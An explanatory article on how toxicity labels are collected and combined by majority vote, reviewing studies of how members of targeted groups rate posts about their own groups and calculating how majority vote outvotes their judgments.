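# Majority vote in toxicity labelling and the judgments of targeted groups

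## How toxicity labels are collected, combined and used

Toxicity labelling means judging whether a piece of online text is rude, demeaning, hateful or otherwise harmful to someone. Researchers and technology companies pay people to do it, usually several for each text, and use the results to train software that scores new text. When the people disagree, a majority vote usually decides the label, so the answer most of them gave is kept and the other answers are dropped from the data.

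When a post is about a social group, majority vote tends to go against the group's members, because they often read such posts differently from other people and are usually few among the labellers. They may see an insult that most outsiders miss. Outsiders also sometimes object to a phrase that the group uses about itself without offence.

The *targeted group* of a post is the identity group that the post attacks, stereotypes or is about. An *annotator* is a person who labels texts (also called a "rater" in some of the literature). *Ingroup annotators* belong to the targeted group of the post they are labelling and *outgroup annotators* do not, so the same person can be an ingroup annotator for one post and an outgroup annotator for another.

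### From a post to a decision

An invented comment under a local news story reads, "The new head teacher is deaf, but she speaks so well you'd never know." The targeted group is deaf people.

Dataset builders first choose which comments to label. A random sample of online comments is mostly harmless. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reported that 8 per cent of the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments, the dataset they released, were toxic. Many dataset builders therefore search for abuse. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 73 relied on keyword or hashtag searches, while others collected posts from pages or accounts where abuse seemed likely. A search for slurs would not find the comment about the head teacher.

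The comment then goes to annotators. According to Wang and colleagues, projects that choose annotators for each text from a larger pool mostly assign two and at most five, while projects in which every annotator labels every text never used more than seven. Some large datasets have more ratings per text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses three datasets with roughly 4, 5 and 11 ratings per text, after texts with few ratings were removed from two of them.

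Annotators often have to pass a test. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes one. The research team's contractor gave applicants 50 screening questions, explained each wrong answer, and required an accuracy of at least 75 per cent. The team left out ambiguous examples about the identity groups under study because it did not want to dictate the correct answer. Without that precaution, a test could exclude people for holding views that researchers want to record.

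Wang and colleagues found no report of annotator demographics for 78 of their 135 datasets, so little is known about who is in most annotator pools. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) reports that 80 per cent of annotators for the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of offensive posts, identified as white. The example of the comment about the head teacher assumes four hearing annotators and one deaf annotator, although five people picked at random would usually include no deaf person.

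Annotators need a definition. The best-known one comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* applies the word "toxicity" to any comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the discussion. Jigsaw preferred the word to "hate speech" or "abuse" because those terms often refer to categories in particular laws or terms of service, and because its research suggested that annotators find toxicity easy to understand. Other projects ask annotators about something narrower, such as hate speech, and 23 of the datasets in the 2025 survey have no reported definition. In the broad sense, "toxicity" means whatever harmful property a dataset's annotators rate.

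Jigsaw's wording doesn't specify who the "someone" is. A hearing annotator may picture a typical reader, who would stay in the discussion, while the deaf annotator may picture herself and think she might leave, because she has heard this compliment before. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object to the definition on similar grounds in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that an effect on readers is a poor basis for treating toxicity as a fixed property of a text, because the same text drives some readers away and draws others in, depending on their relation to it. They also point out that the definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, whereas under the annotation scheme either is enough.

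With Borkan and colleagues' four answer options, the invented ratings might look like this:

| Annotator | Relation to the targeted group | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | ingroup (deaf) | Very toxic |
| B | outgroup (hearing) | Hard to say |
| C | outgroup (hearing) | Not toxic |
| D | outgroup (hearing) | Not toxic |
| E | outgroup (hearing) | Not toxic |

The five separate answers are the *annotator-level labels*. The dataset builder reduces them to a yes or no by picking a cut-off, for instance by counting "Very toxic" and "Toxic" as toxic and the other two options as not toxic. One of the five answers then counts as toxic. The shares, 0.2 for toxic and 0.8 for not toxic, form the *soft label*. The *majority label* is "not toxic".

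Civil Comments gives each comment a soft label between 0 and 1, the fraction of raters who thought that the attribute applied. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) explains that any value of 0.5 or more counts as toxic for evaluation. This turns the soft label into a majority label, so a comment at 0.4 is treated the same as a comment at 0.

The term "majority vote" is sometimes also used for averaging. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) used posts with six ratings each on a scale from 1 to 5, counted a post as toxic if its average rating was above 2.5, and described the outcome as a majority vote. But ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 average about 2.67, which makes the post toxic even though only two of the six annotators rated it above the middle of the scale.

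How much of the deaf annotator's judgment is preserved depends on which of these forms the builder keeps. The soft label of 0.2 shows that one person in five objected, but not whether that person was deaf. The majority label omits her objection entirely. Annotator-level labels preserve her answer, but they show that it came from a deaf person only if somebody also recorded who is deaf. Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 of their individual annotations, and VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* covers a release of separate ratings by almost 9,000 people. The Gab Hate Corpus, used in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), identifies each of its 18 annotators by an anonymous number, which lets researchers follow one person from post to post but does not by itself reveal that person's group.

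Many dataset builders keep only the single label. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that used a simple majority rule, 27 that brought in additional annotators and 8 that resolved disagreements in meetings. Another 9 discarded the texts on which annotators disagreed, which would remove the comment about the head teacher.

Developers then use the labelled texts to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. They show it many thousands of these texts and adjust it until its outputs match the labels. The invented comment is included as an example of harmless text. The finished classifier gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it must choose a second cut-off. A platform might remove everything above 0.9, send anything between 0.7 and 0.9 to a human moderator, and leave the rest up. Such cut-offs often have little justification. Hartmann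 and colleagues found that researchers who used Perspective API picked values such as 0.7 ad hoc and often did not report them.

### Why the labels were combined

The practice of combining labels developed on tasks with a right answer, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bicycle, and it made good sense there. An annotator who gives the wrong answer to such a question has probably slipped or is rushing. A majority vote removes these errors as long as annotators are right more often than not and do not all make the same mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes how researchers extended this approach to subjective questions, treating annotators as "noisy sensors" whose errors should be removed statistically.

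Using a single label per text is also cheaper and more convenient. A standard classifier needs one target per text, and a test set with one answer per text gives a single accuracy figure that anybody can compare. Accounting for variation among annotators requires more of them. In the simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on a toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when researchers modelled distinct groups of raters working on separate batches. Few labelling budgets cover that many raters. Munir and colleagues add that many AI teams regard subjectivity as a source of bias and a threat to reproducibility, and so resist diverse annotator pools even when they accept the ethical case for them.

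Careful training does not seem to remove most of the disagreement about toxicity, as it should if inattention were the main cause. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), researchers recruited students from several ethnic backgrounds, trained them, and gave them detailed instructions. Their agreement on toxicity reached 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Three earlier datasets listed in the paper scored 0.46, 0.51 and 0.64. Alpha cannot separate carelessness from honest difference, so these figures do not prove that the students saw the posts differently, but they make it hard to attribute all the disagreement to carelessness. The project still used a majority vote of three annotators to settle toxicity labels that a late check had called into question.

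Wang and colleagues say majority voting assumes that a true answer exists and is worth having, and that consensus among annotators reflects it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the instructions annotators receive. If a platform wants to know whether a post breaks a rule it has written, it makes sense to use a single label and train annotators to apply the rule consistently. Other projects aim to record the range of opinion. For the data in *Personas with Attitudes*, annotators had to say how toxic or offensive a post seemed "to you". A sincere answer to that question is hard to call an error, so it is unclear what a majority vote would correct.

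### Disagreement as information

Perspectivism is the view that some disagreement among annotators is worth keeping. Perspectivists hold that on questions such as offensiveness, differing answers carry information about the text and about the people reading it. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) credits Cabitza and colleagues with formally stating the position in 2023, and distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. Under weak perspectivism, a researcher may give some annotators more weight than others but still produces one label, so the deaf annotator's answer might count double. Under strong perspectivism, the researcher keeps all five answers and studies or predicts the whole spread. Part of the support for perspectivism comes from outside toxicity research. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on natural language inference, the task of judging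 whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as more ratings came in, although random errors should have averaged out. In toxicity labelling, answers also vary with identity. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that the odds of a toxic rating were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants, with other factors held constant.

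Still, not every dissenting answer is informative. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, sorted a sample of its annotators' disagreements by cause. Some were errors, some were cases where both answers were correct, and some followed from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. Disagreements that fit none of these causes went into a separate category, which a perspectivist would examine first. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, traces disagreement to the data and the task as well as to the annotator. The table above does not show why annotator A dissented. She may have reacted as many deaf readers would, held a purely personal view, or clicked the wrong box. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing answers across many posts and annotators.

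### Where the labels are used

Comment moderation is the oldest use of toxicity labels. Publishers use Perspective API to warn people about a comment before they post it, to help moderators with their queues, and to let readers filter what they see. By Jigsaw's count, it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's final day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues discuss alternatives including OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which has thirteen fixed categories, and open models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take their definition of harm from a written policy that the operator supplies.

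Language model developers also use toxicity classifiers to filter training data, removing any text the classifier flags. Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this with Perspective. If the classifier scores a dialect or a reclaimed word too high, that language becomes rarer in the training data. Developers then use classifiers to score the finished models' outputs. Of the 241 papers in the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. People also rate the safety of chatbot replies directly, as in the DICES dataset, and there too someone has to decide how to handle disagreement among the raters.

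A judgment like annotator A's can therefore be lost when the pool contains nobody from the targeted group, at either cut-off, in the vote, or in training. Keeping her answer in the dataset does not guarantee that it will count. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets with individual ratings and found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. They did not look at group membership, but an ingroup annotator whom the others outvote on posts about her group is in much the same position. However many opinions a platform stores, it must still remove the comment, flag it or leave it up. At which stage is the targeted group's judgment lost, and do the methods that keep disagreement let it affect the platform's decision?

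## How members of targeted groups judge differently

To find out whether other deaf readers share annotator A's objection to the comment about the head teacher, researchers need many posts about a group, each rated by several members of the group and several non-members. Few datasets have this structure. In those that come closest, members and non-members often disagree, but members do not always see more harm.

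### Posts about eight groups

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, made the comparison for eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. They took 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a dataset of statements about minorities written by a language model, such as the claim that all Asians love kung fu films. Half of the 2,520 were toxic by Toxigen's own scores. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then wrote two discussion threads around each statement, one hostile and one harmless, with a comment before the statement and a reply after it. Members of the targeted groups judged whether the threads looked realistic, and the 4,302 that passed brought the dataset to 6,822 posts.

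The 828 annotators all lived in the United States and came through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Six of them rated each post from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic), three from the targeted group and three from outside it. They saw the statements alone first and the threads in a second phase, so that the threads would not influence the first ratings.

For a post about LGBTQ+ people, annotators rated how toxic, offensive or harmful it was "to the lgbtq+ community". A heterosexual annotator's rating is therefore an estimate of the effect on other people, who can say whether the estimate is right.

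Ingroup and outgroup annotators disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call a disagreement *missed harm* when the ingroup finds a post toxic and the outgroup does not, and *amplified harm* when the reverse is true. The comment about the head teacher would be missed harm if other deaf readers agreed with annotator A. It would be amplified harm if hearing annotators flagged a deaf comedian's joke about her own hearing aids and deaf annotators saw nothing wrong with it. Suvarna and colleagues used the ingroup's judgment as the standard both in these definitions and in training and testing classifiers.

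Amplified harm was more common overall, but the balance varied by group. The last column of the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Targeted group | Posts | Commoner disagreement | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 690 | Missed harm | 0.32 |
| Black people | 788 | Amplified harm | 0.32 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 945 | Amplified harm | 0.30 |
| Women | 1,029 | Amplified harm | 0.47 |
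| Jewish people | 828 | Amplified harm | 0.41 |
| Latino people | 796 | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |
| Mexican people | 859 | Roughly balanced | 0.40 |
| Muslim people | 882 | Roughly balanced | 0.34 |

The gaps between the typical ratings of group members and outsiders were widest for posts about Asian people, Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Outsiders underestimated the harm of posts about Asian people and overestimated it for the other three groups. Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that outsiders overestimate harm because Americans have become more sensitive to attacks on women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. This is plausible, but it cannot be tested with ratings alone, and it does not explain why outsiders underestimate the harm of posts about Asian people.

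Adding a thread to a comment reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for Asian and Black people. It increased disagreement for the other six groups, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. A dataset of isolated comments may therefore misrepresent how much insiders and outsiders would disagree on a real platform, where readers see the surrounding conversation.

Some of the 27.5 per cent would have occurred even if group membership made no difference. Suppose that every annotator, in or out of the group, has a 20 per cent chance of calling a certain post toxic. Two panels of three, each deciding by majority, would give that post different labels about 19 per cent of the time. Without a comparison between two panels drawn from the same group, nobody can say how much of the 27.5 per cent comes from membership. The direction of the disagreements is better evidence that membership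 matters, because chance would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often. Instead, the disagreements over posts about Asian people and posts about Black people lean in opposite directions.

A language model wrote the statements, and real abuse may be more varied or more indirect. The insiders were also a narrow selection of each group. For example, 90 per cent of the Jewish annotators were men, and 93 per cent of the women who rated posts about women were Christian. Suvarna and colleagues warn that a group's combined score hides the range of views within it.

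### Stricter about some comments, more lenient about others

Goyal and colleagues took real comments on news stories from Civil Comments, choosing 8,500 that mention Black people, 8,500 that mention LGBTQ people and 8,500 others. Each comment received ratings from five African American annotators, five LGBTQ annotators and five annotators who belonged to neither group. The researchers deliberately excluded members of both groups from the third pool, which served as the control, so it probably contrasts with the other two a little more sharply than a random pool would.

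Goyal and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an annotator who calls 20 per cent of comments toxic has odds of 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.64, the figure in the previous section for LGBTQ+ participants in another study, would raise those odds to 0.41 and the share of toxic ratings to about 29 per cent. Most of Goyal and colleagues' ratios are much smaller. The table uses the control pool as the baseline, so a value above 1 means that the identity pool was more likely to apply the label.

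| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

A ratio of 1.04 would raise the share of comments an annotator calls toxic from, say, 20 per cent to about 21 per cent. With hundreds of thousands of ratings, even a difference that small can be statistically significant. The African American pool did not differ reliably from the control pool on toxicity. Its members labelled fewer comments as insults and more as threats, so they were not consistently stricter or more lenient than the control pool.

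Pools can disagree about individual comments even when the ratio is near 1. The African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4 per cent of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so for 12.5 per cent. Neither identity pool consistently rated comments as more or less toxic than the control pool did, so the differences cancelled out in the average. The averages also cover every comment in the study, whether or not it concerned the raters' own group. Two thirds of the comments the African American pool rated had not been chosen for mentioning Black people, and when a comment was about gay marriage, most of the pool's members did not belong to the group it concerned.

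Several of the comments that divided the pools most sharply show why disagreement occurs in both directions. One remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American annotators called it toxic, and none of the control annotators did. Another complained sarcastically that a suspect was not brown enough to count as a terrorist. All the control annotators called this comment toxic, and no African American annotator did. The comment mocks a double standard, and the control annotators may have reacted to its racial wording and missed the irony. Similarly, four of the five control annotators labelled a comment toxic in which the writer feared for the gay members of the family, and no LGBTQ annotator did.

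These examples come from the extreme end of a set of 25,500 comments, where chance plays a part. If a comment divides everyone evenly, two pools of five raters will split completely in a given direction about once in a thousand times. Random variation would also produce a symmetrical spread of differences. Goyal and colleagues point out that 71 per cent of the comments with large disagreement mention an identity group, against about half of those with no disagreement. But about two thirds of all the comments were chosen because they mention one of the two groups, so if the paper counts mentions the same way, 71 per cent is only slightly more than expected. The contrast comes mainly from the lower share among comments on which the pools agreed exactly. The content of the examples makes a group difference credible, but it does not establish how common such cases are.

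*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examines how strictly people judge online comments in general. Its researchers recruited 17,280 people in the United States, gave each of them 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and aimed for five ratings per comment. The final dataset has 107,620 comments, and the researchers deliberately included many on which people were likely to disagree. LGBTQ+ participants were more likely to call an arbitrary online comment at least moderately toxic (odds ratio 1.64). Because the researchers chose comments without regard to the participant's own group, this result does not show how LGBTQ+ people judged comments about LGBTQ+ people.

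That distinction may explain an apparent conflict. LGBTQ+ participants were stricter than others in this survey and very slightly stricter in the study by Goyal and colleagues, yet in *ModelCitizens* they gave lower toxicity ratings than outsiders to posts about their own group. These results can all be true, because a person who has little patience with insults and threats in general might still recognise that a particular sentence about gay people is harmless, while an outsider rates it as more toxic out of caution about a sensitive subject. The studies also differed in their questions and texts, so this is only one possible explanation.

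Reclaimed words, which are slurs that their targets have adopted for themselves, are the usual example of an ingroup being more lenient. In an invented example, a gay man posts that his "queer book club" needs a bigger room. An outsider who knows the word mainly as an insult might flag the post, while most members of the club would read it as an ordinary announcement. A rule that counted the ingroup as "more sensitive" would get this post wrong. But the same members might object to a comment that praises gay men for their natural talent for decorating, which an outsider could take as a compliment.

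Few studies have directly measured how people judge reclaimed words, although they are a popular example. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined ratings of posts in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans, that contained a reclaimed form of an anti-Black slur. Conservative raters scored these posts as markedly more racist than liberal raters did, but the paper reported no corresponding difference between Black and white raters. The two groups also did not differ in how offensive they found African American English overall, although unfamiliarity with a dialect could plausibly amplify harm too. A reclaimed word is usually acceptable only from certain speakers, and the raters were not shown who wrote each post, so Black raters had good reason to hesitate.

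### Beliefs and experience

The result for the reclaimed slur raises the possibility that apparent differences between groups are partly differences in opinion. Sap and colleagues examined this in two studies. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism on a five-point scale. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. They then answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

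Black participants did find the anti-Black posts more offensive, with an average of 3.85 against 3.59 for white participants. That gap is about 0.3 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread, and it did not appear in the ratings of racism. Beliefs made a much larger difference:

| Characteristic of the annotator | Link with rating anti-Black posts offensive | Link with rating them racist |
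|---|---|---|
| Scores high on the racist beliefs scale | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Believes hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Believes offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |

These figures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one quantity that another explains, so the racist beliefs scale accounts for about 26 per cent of the variation in how offensive each participant found the anti-Black posts on average. In a pool with equal numbers of Black and white participants, a gap of 0.3 standard deviations would account for about 2 per cent. Neither percentage measures how much of the variation among single ratings identity explains, because averaging over five posts has already removed much of the noise. But for posts that attack Black people, annotators' scores on the racist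 beliefs scale predicted their average ratings far better than their race did.

In the second study, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives rated each post. Participants with high scores for racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts lower, and the researchers reported no significant difference by race. Only about 35 participants were Black, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

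Identity may still matter, because it is connected to beliefs, and the correlations in the first study take each characteristic separately. If growing up Black in America makes people more likely to believe that hate speech does harm, and this belief raises their ratings, then the belief partly explains why the groups differ. Researchers who want to explain why annotators disagree should ask about beliefs. But the gap between Black and white ratings, whatever its cause, is the relevant quantity for learning whether the people a post attacks find it harmful. That gap was small on these five posts partly because almost everybody found them offensive.

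Experience can also be studied separately from identity, with the same caution. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that 29 per cent of participants said they had been targets of toxic content. Their odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.48 times those of other participants. People who had witnessed toxic content aimed at others had lower odds, with a ratio of 0.78. The researchers suggest that former targets feel for the people under attack, while regular witnesses have become used to abuse or compare new comments with worse ones. The data don't establish either explanation. The survey also asked about these experiences after the rating task, so participants who had just called many comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being targets.

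The odds of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ participants already take into account whether they had been targets of harassment, because the statistical model holds the other characteristics constant. Harassment, as measured by a single yes-or-no answer, therefore does not explain the whole difference. The full gap may be larger than 1.64, since harassment is more common among LGBTQ+ people and the model estimates its effect separately.

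Other characteristics mattered as much. Participants who considered religion very important had odds 1.84 times those of participants who did not consider it important, the largest ratio in the survey. The odds ratio for parents was 1.33. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority had a small effect, with a ratio of 1.13. That category combines Black, Asian and other minority participants, and the comments were not selected to concern any of these groups. If missed and amplified harm vary by group as they do in *ModelCitizens*, a combined figure will tend to hide the differences.

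### Differences within groups

The effect of a rater's gender can change with the texts being rated. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women rated anti-Black posts 0.32 of a standard deviation higher than men did. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Black and white participants, although the posts were not about women. The survey of 17,280 people found no significant difference between men and women in overall toxicity ratings. An earlier study cited by Goyal and colleagues found that women gave lower toxicity ratings than men on a set of Wikipedia comments. Adjusting a new dataset's labels for gender based on one of these results could make them worse.

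*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough ratings per conversation to allow a closer look at differences within groups. It contains safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced pool of raters, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering implausibly fast, which left 104. They counted a rater as finding a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations. The ratings therefore cover more than toxicity, and the researchers did not match raters to conversations about their own group.

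All raters rated the same conversations, so differences between their ratings cannot come from differences in material. The ratings still varied a great deal. Which group agreed most among themselves depends on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement on a standard measure of reliability. On two measures of how strongly ratings cluster on one answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics play a larger part in safety judgments than others, and that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

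*DICES* has many ratings per conversation but few people per group: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters after the removals. A handful of unusually strict people can move the average of a group that small, and they will move it on all 350 conversations, so having the same raters label more conversations would not fix the problem.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reanalysed the *DICES* ratings, estimating the effect of each rater characteristic while holding the others constant. Ratings did not clearly differ between men and women or between the main racial groups. The only racial category that stood out was a residual one with seven people. Combinations of race and gender had stronger effects. Women reported fewer safety problems than men among Asian raters, but more among white and South Asian raters. The effect of age also varied by racial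 group.

These results are consistent with the near-zero averages in the study by Goyal and colleagues, because opposite effects in subgroups can cancel out in the average for the whole group. But dividing raters into smaller subgroups also makes it easier to find patterns that would vanish with new raters. In the American part of the data, each racial group has 13 to 25 people, so splitting by gender leaves about a dozen or fewer in each subgroup. Researchers should retest the combined effects of race and gender with more participants before anyone bases a labelling policy on them.

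Some of the disagreement in *DICES* also evidently comes from raters misreading the task, not from differences in values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of readable rules to each rater's answers, such as marking a conversation as unsafe if it contains false claims and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared these rules with ones learned from safety experts' labels. Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the *user* had written something harmful, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply.

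Other raters understood the task but used their own judgment where the guidelines were unclear. They considered it unsafe for the chatbot to dodge a hateful remark without rejecting it, or to ask a friendly question that invited more such remarks. The experts had labelled these replies as safe. If misreadings or personal judgments like these are more common in one group, a researcher who compares only group averages will mistake them for a difference in values. Asking raters to explain a sample of their answers, or correcting the instructions and collecting new ratings, would help show whether the groups' values really differ.

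Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups that look more like differences in judgment. In one conversation, the user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot answered warmly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot offered what could pass for medical advice about tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree labelled it unsafe, and raters with a high school education or less did not. Neither conversation attacks a group, so these cases show demographic differences in general, not how targeted groups judge. The method's rules can only make a conversation count as less safe, so they can describe why a group saw harm but not why it considered something harmless. The method would therefore be poorly suited to studying reclaimed words.

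The researchers warn against using group patterns to predict what an individual will decide. In a 2018 study of online hate that Suvarna and colleagues cite, Salminen and colleagues found that interpretations varied by country but more by individual. On a comment about deafness, a deaf annotator's answer is probably better evidence of what deaf readers think than a hearing annotator's guess, but it is still one answer from a group whose members disagree. To learn whether annotator A's objection is widely shared, a dataset builder would have to ask several more deaf people about the same comment.

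## What majority vote does to a minority's judgment

A dataset builder who settles labels by majority vote may record the comment about the head teacher as harmless even if most deaf readers object to it. How often this happens depends on how many annotators are deaf and how far their judgments differ from those of hearing annotators.

### The chance of a toxic label

Let *s* be the share of the annotator pool that belongs to the targeted group. Ingroup annotators call a certain post toxic with probability *a*, and outgroup annotators do so with probability *b*. An annotator picked at random then calls it toxic with probability

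q = sa + (1 − s)b

This is the average of the two probabilities, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose that a dataset builder picks an odd number *n* of annotators from a large pool and that they answer independently. The number who say "toxic" then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The chance that exactly *k* of them say "toxic" is

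C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding up these chances for every *k* above half of *n* gives the chance that the majority label is "toxic".

For the comment about the head teacher, suppose that 13 per cent of the pool is deaf (s = 0.13), and that deaf annotators call the comment toxic 80 per cent of the time (a = 0.8) and hearing annotators 30 per cent of the time (b = 0.3). Then *q* is 0.365, and a majority vote of five annotators from this pool will label the comment toxic about 26 per cent of the time. The figure would be about 94 per cent for five deaf annotators and 16 per cent for five hearing annotators, so the mixed pool's result is much closer to that of a pool with no deaf people than to that of an all-deaf pool.

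Most panels of five contain too few deaf annotators to change the outcome:

| Ingroup annotators among the five | Share of panels | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 37% | 30% |
| 2 | 11% | 49% |
| 3 or more | under 2% | 72% or higher |

About half of all panels include no deaf person, so there is no ingroup judgment to outvote. When a panel has exactly one deaf member and she calls the comment toxic, as annotator A did, the majority label is toxic only if at least two of the four hearing members agree with her. That happens about 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise they outvote her.

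The same arithmetic applies to amplified harm. For the deaf comedian's joke about her hearing aids, suppose a = 0.3 and b = 0.8. Then *q* is 0.735, and a majority vote of five annotators from the pool will label the joke toxic about 88 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for five deaf annotators.

A gap of 50 percentage points between the groups is large. The pools in the study by Goyal and colleagues differed far less when averaged over thousands of comments. If deaf annotators called a comment toxic 35 per cent of the time and hearing annotators 30 per cent, a deaf panel would label it toxic about 24 per cent of the time and a mixed panel about 17 per cent. Majority vote does the most damage on posts that sharply divide the groups, such as the remark in that study about a killer's race.

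However, 13 per cent overstates many groups' share of annotators. In the pool that labelled the Social Bias Inference Corpus, only 4 per cent of annotators were Black, according to *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023). With *s* = 0.04 and the first pair of probabilities, 82 per cent of five-person panels would have no ingroup member, and the chance of a toxic label would fall to 19 per cent. For most datasets, nobody can calculate *s*. For example, only 6 of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed have any reported information on annotators' sexual orientation.

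Lowering the number of votes needed for a toxic label recovers missed harm but adds to amplified harm, because it makes every post more likely to count as toxic, whoever objected. Wang and colleagues mention datasets in which a text counts as toxic once the positive answers pass a chosen threshold. If two answers out of five were enough, the comment about the head teacher would be labelled toxic about 60 per cent of the time, up from 26, but the comedian's joke would be labelled toxic about 98 per cent of the time, up from 88.

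Discarding every text on which annotators disagree, as the builders of nine datasets in the survey did, is no more neutral than majority vote. All five annotators would agree about the head teacher comment only 11 per cent of the time, and in 94 per cent of those cases they would label it non-toxic. The comment would usually be dropped from the dataset, and if it stayed, it would almost always be labelled non-toxic.

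### Why more annotators do not help

A dataset builder who worries about small panels might hire more people. In the first example this makes the result worse:

| Annotators per post | Chance of a toxic label |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26% |
| 11 | 18% |
| 21 | 10% |
| 101 | 0.3% |

With 101 annotators, about 13 will be deaf, and about 10 of those will call the comment toxic. The data will almost certainly include their answers, but also those of about 88 hearing people, most of whom see nothing wrong. A small panel sometimes produces a toxic label because it happens to include several deaf people or several hearing people who object, but this is much less likely with a larger panel.

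Adding annotators makes a majority vote for "toxic" more likely if *q* is above one half and less likely if it is below. In this example *q* reaches one half only when deaf people make up 40 per cent of the pool. Few pools come near that unless researchers recruit for it, as Suvarna and colleagues did for *ModelCitizens* with three ingroup and three outgroup annotators per post. With deaf people at 13 per cent of the pool, *q* would be only 0.391 even if every deaf annotator called the comment toxic.

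These results may seem to conflict with the Condorcet jury theorem, a classic argument for trusting majorities. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with one true answer. If each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter's chance is worse than even, adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

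To apply the theorem to toxicity, somebody must first decide which answer is true, and the theorem gives no basis for that decision. Suvarna and colleagues used the answer that most of the targeted group would give. By that standard, a randomly chosen annotator has a 36.5 per cent chance of being right about the head teacher comment, so the theorem predicts that the majority vote of a large panel will be wrong. If the true answer is instead the one that most of the pool would give, a random annotator has a 63.5 per cent chance of being right, and the majority vote of a large panel will nearly always be right too. But deaf annotators are then wrong about the comment 80 per cent of the time, because there are few of them in the pool.

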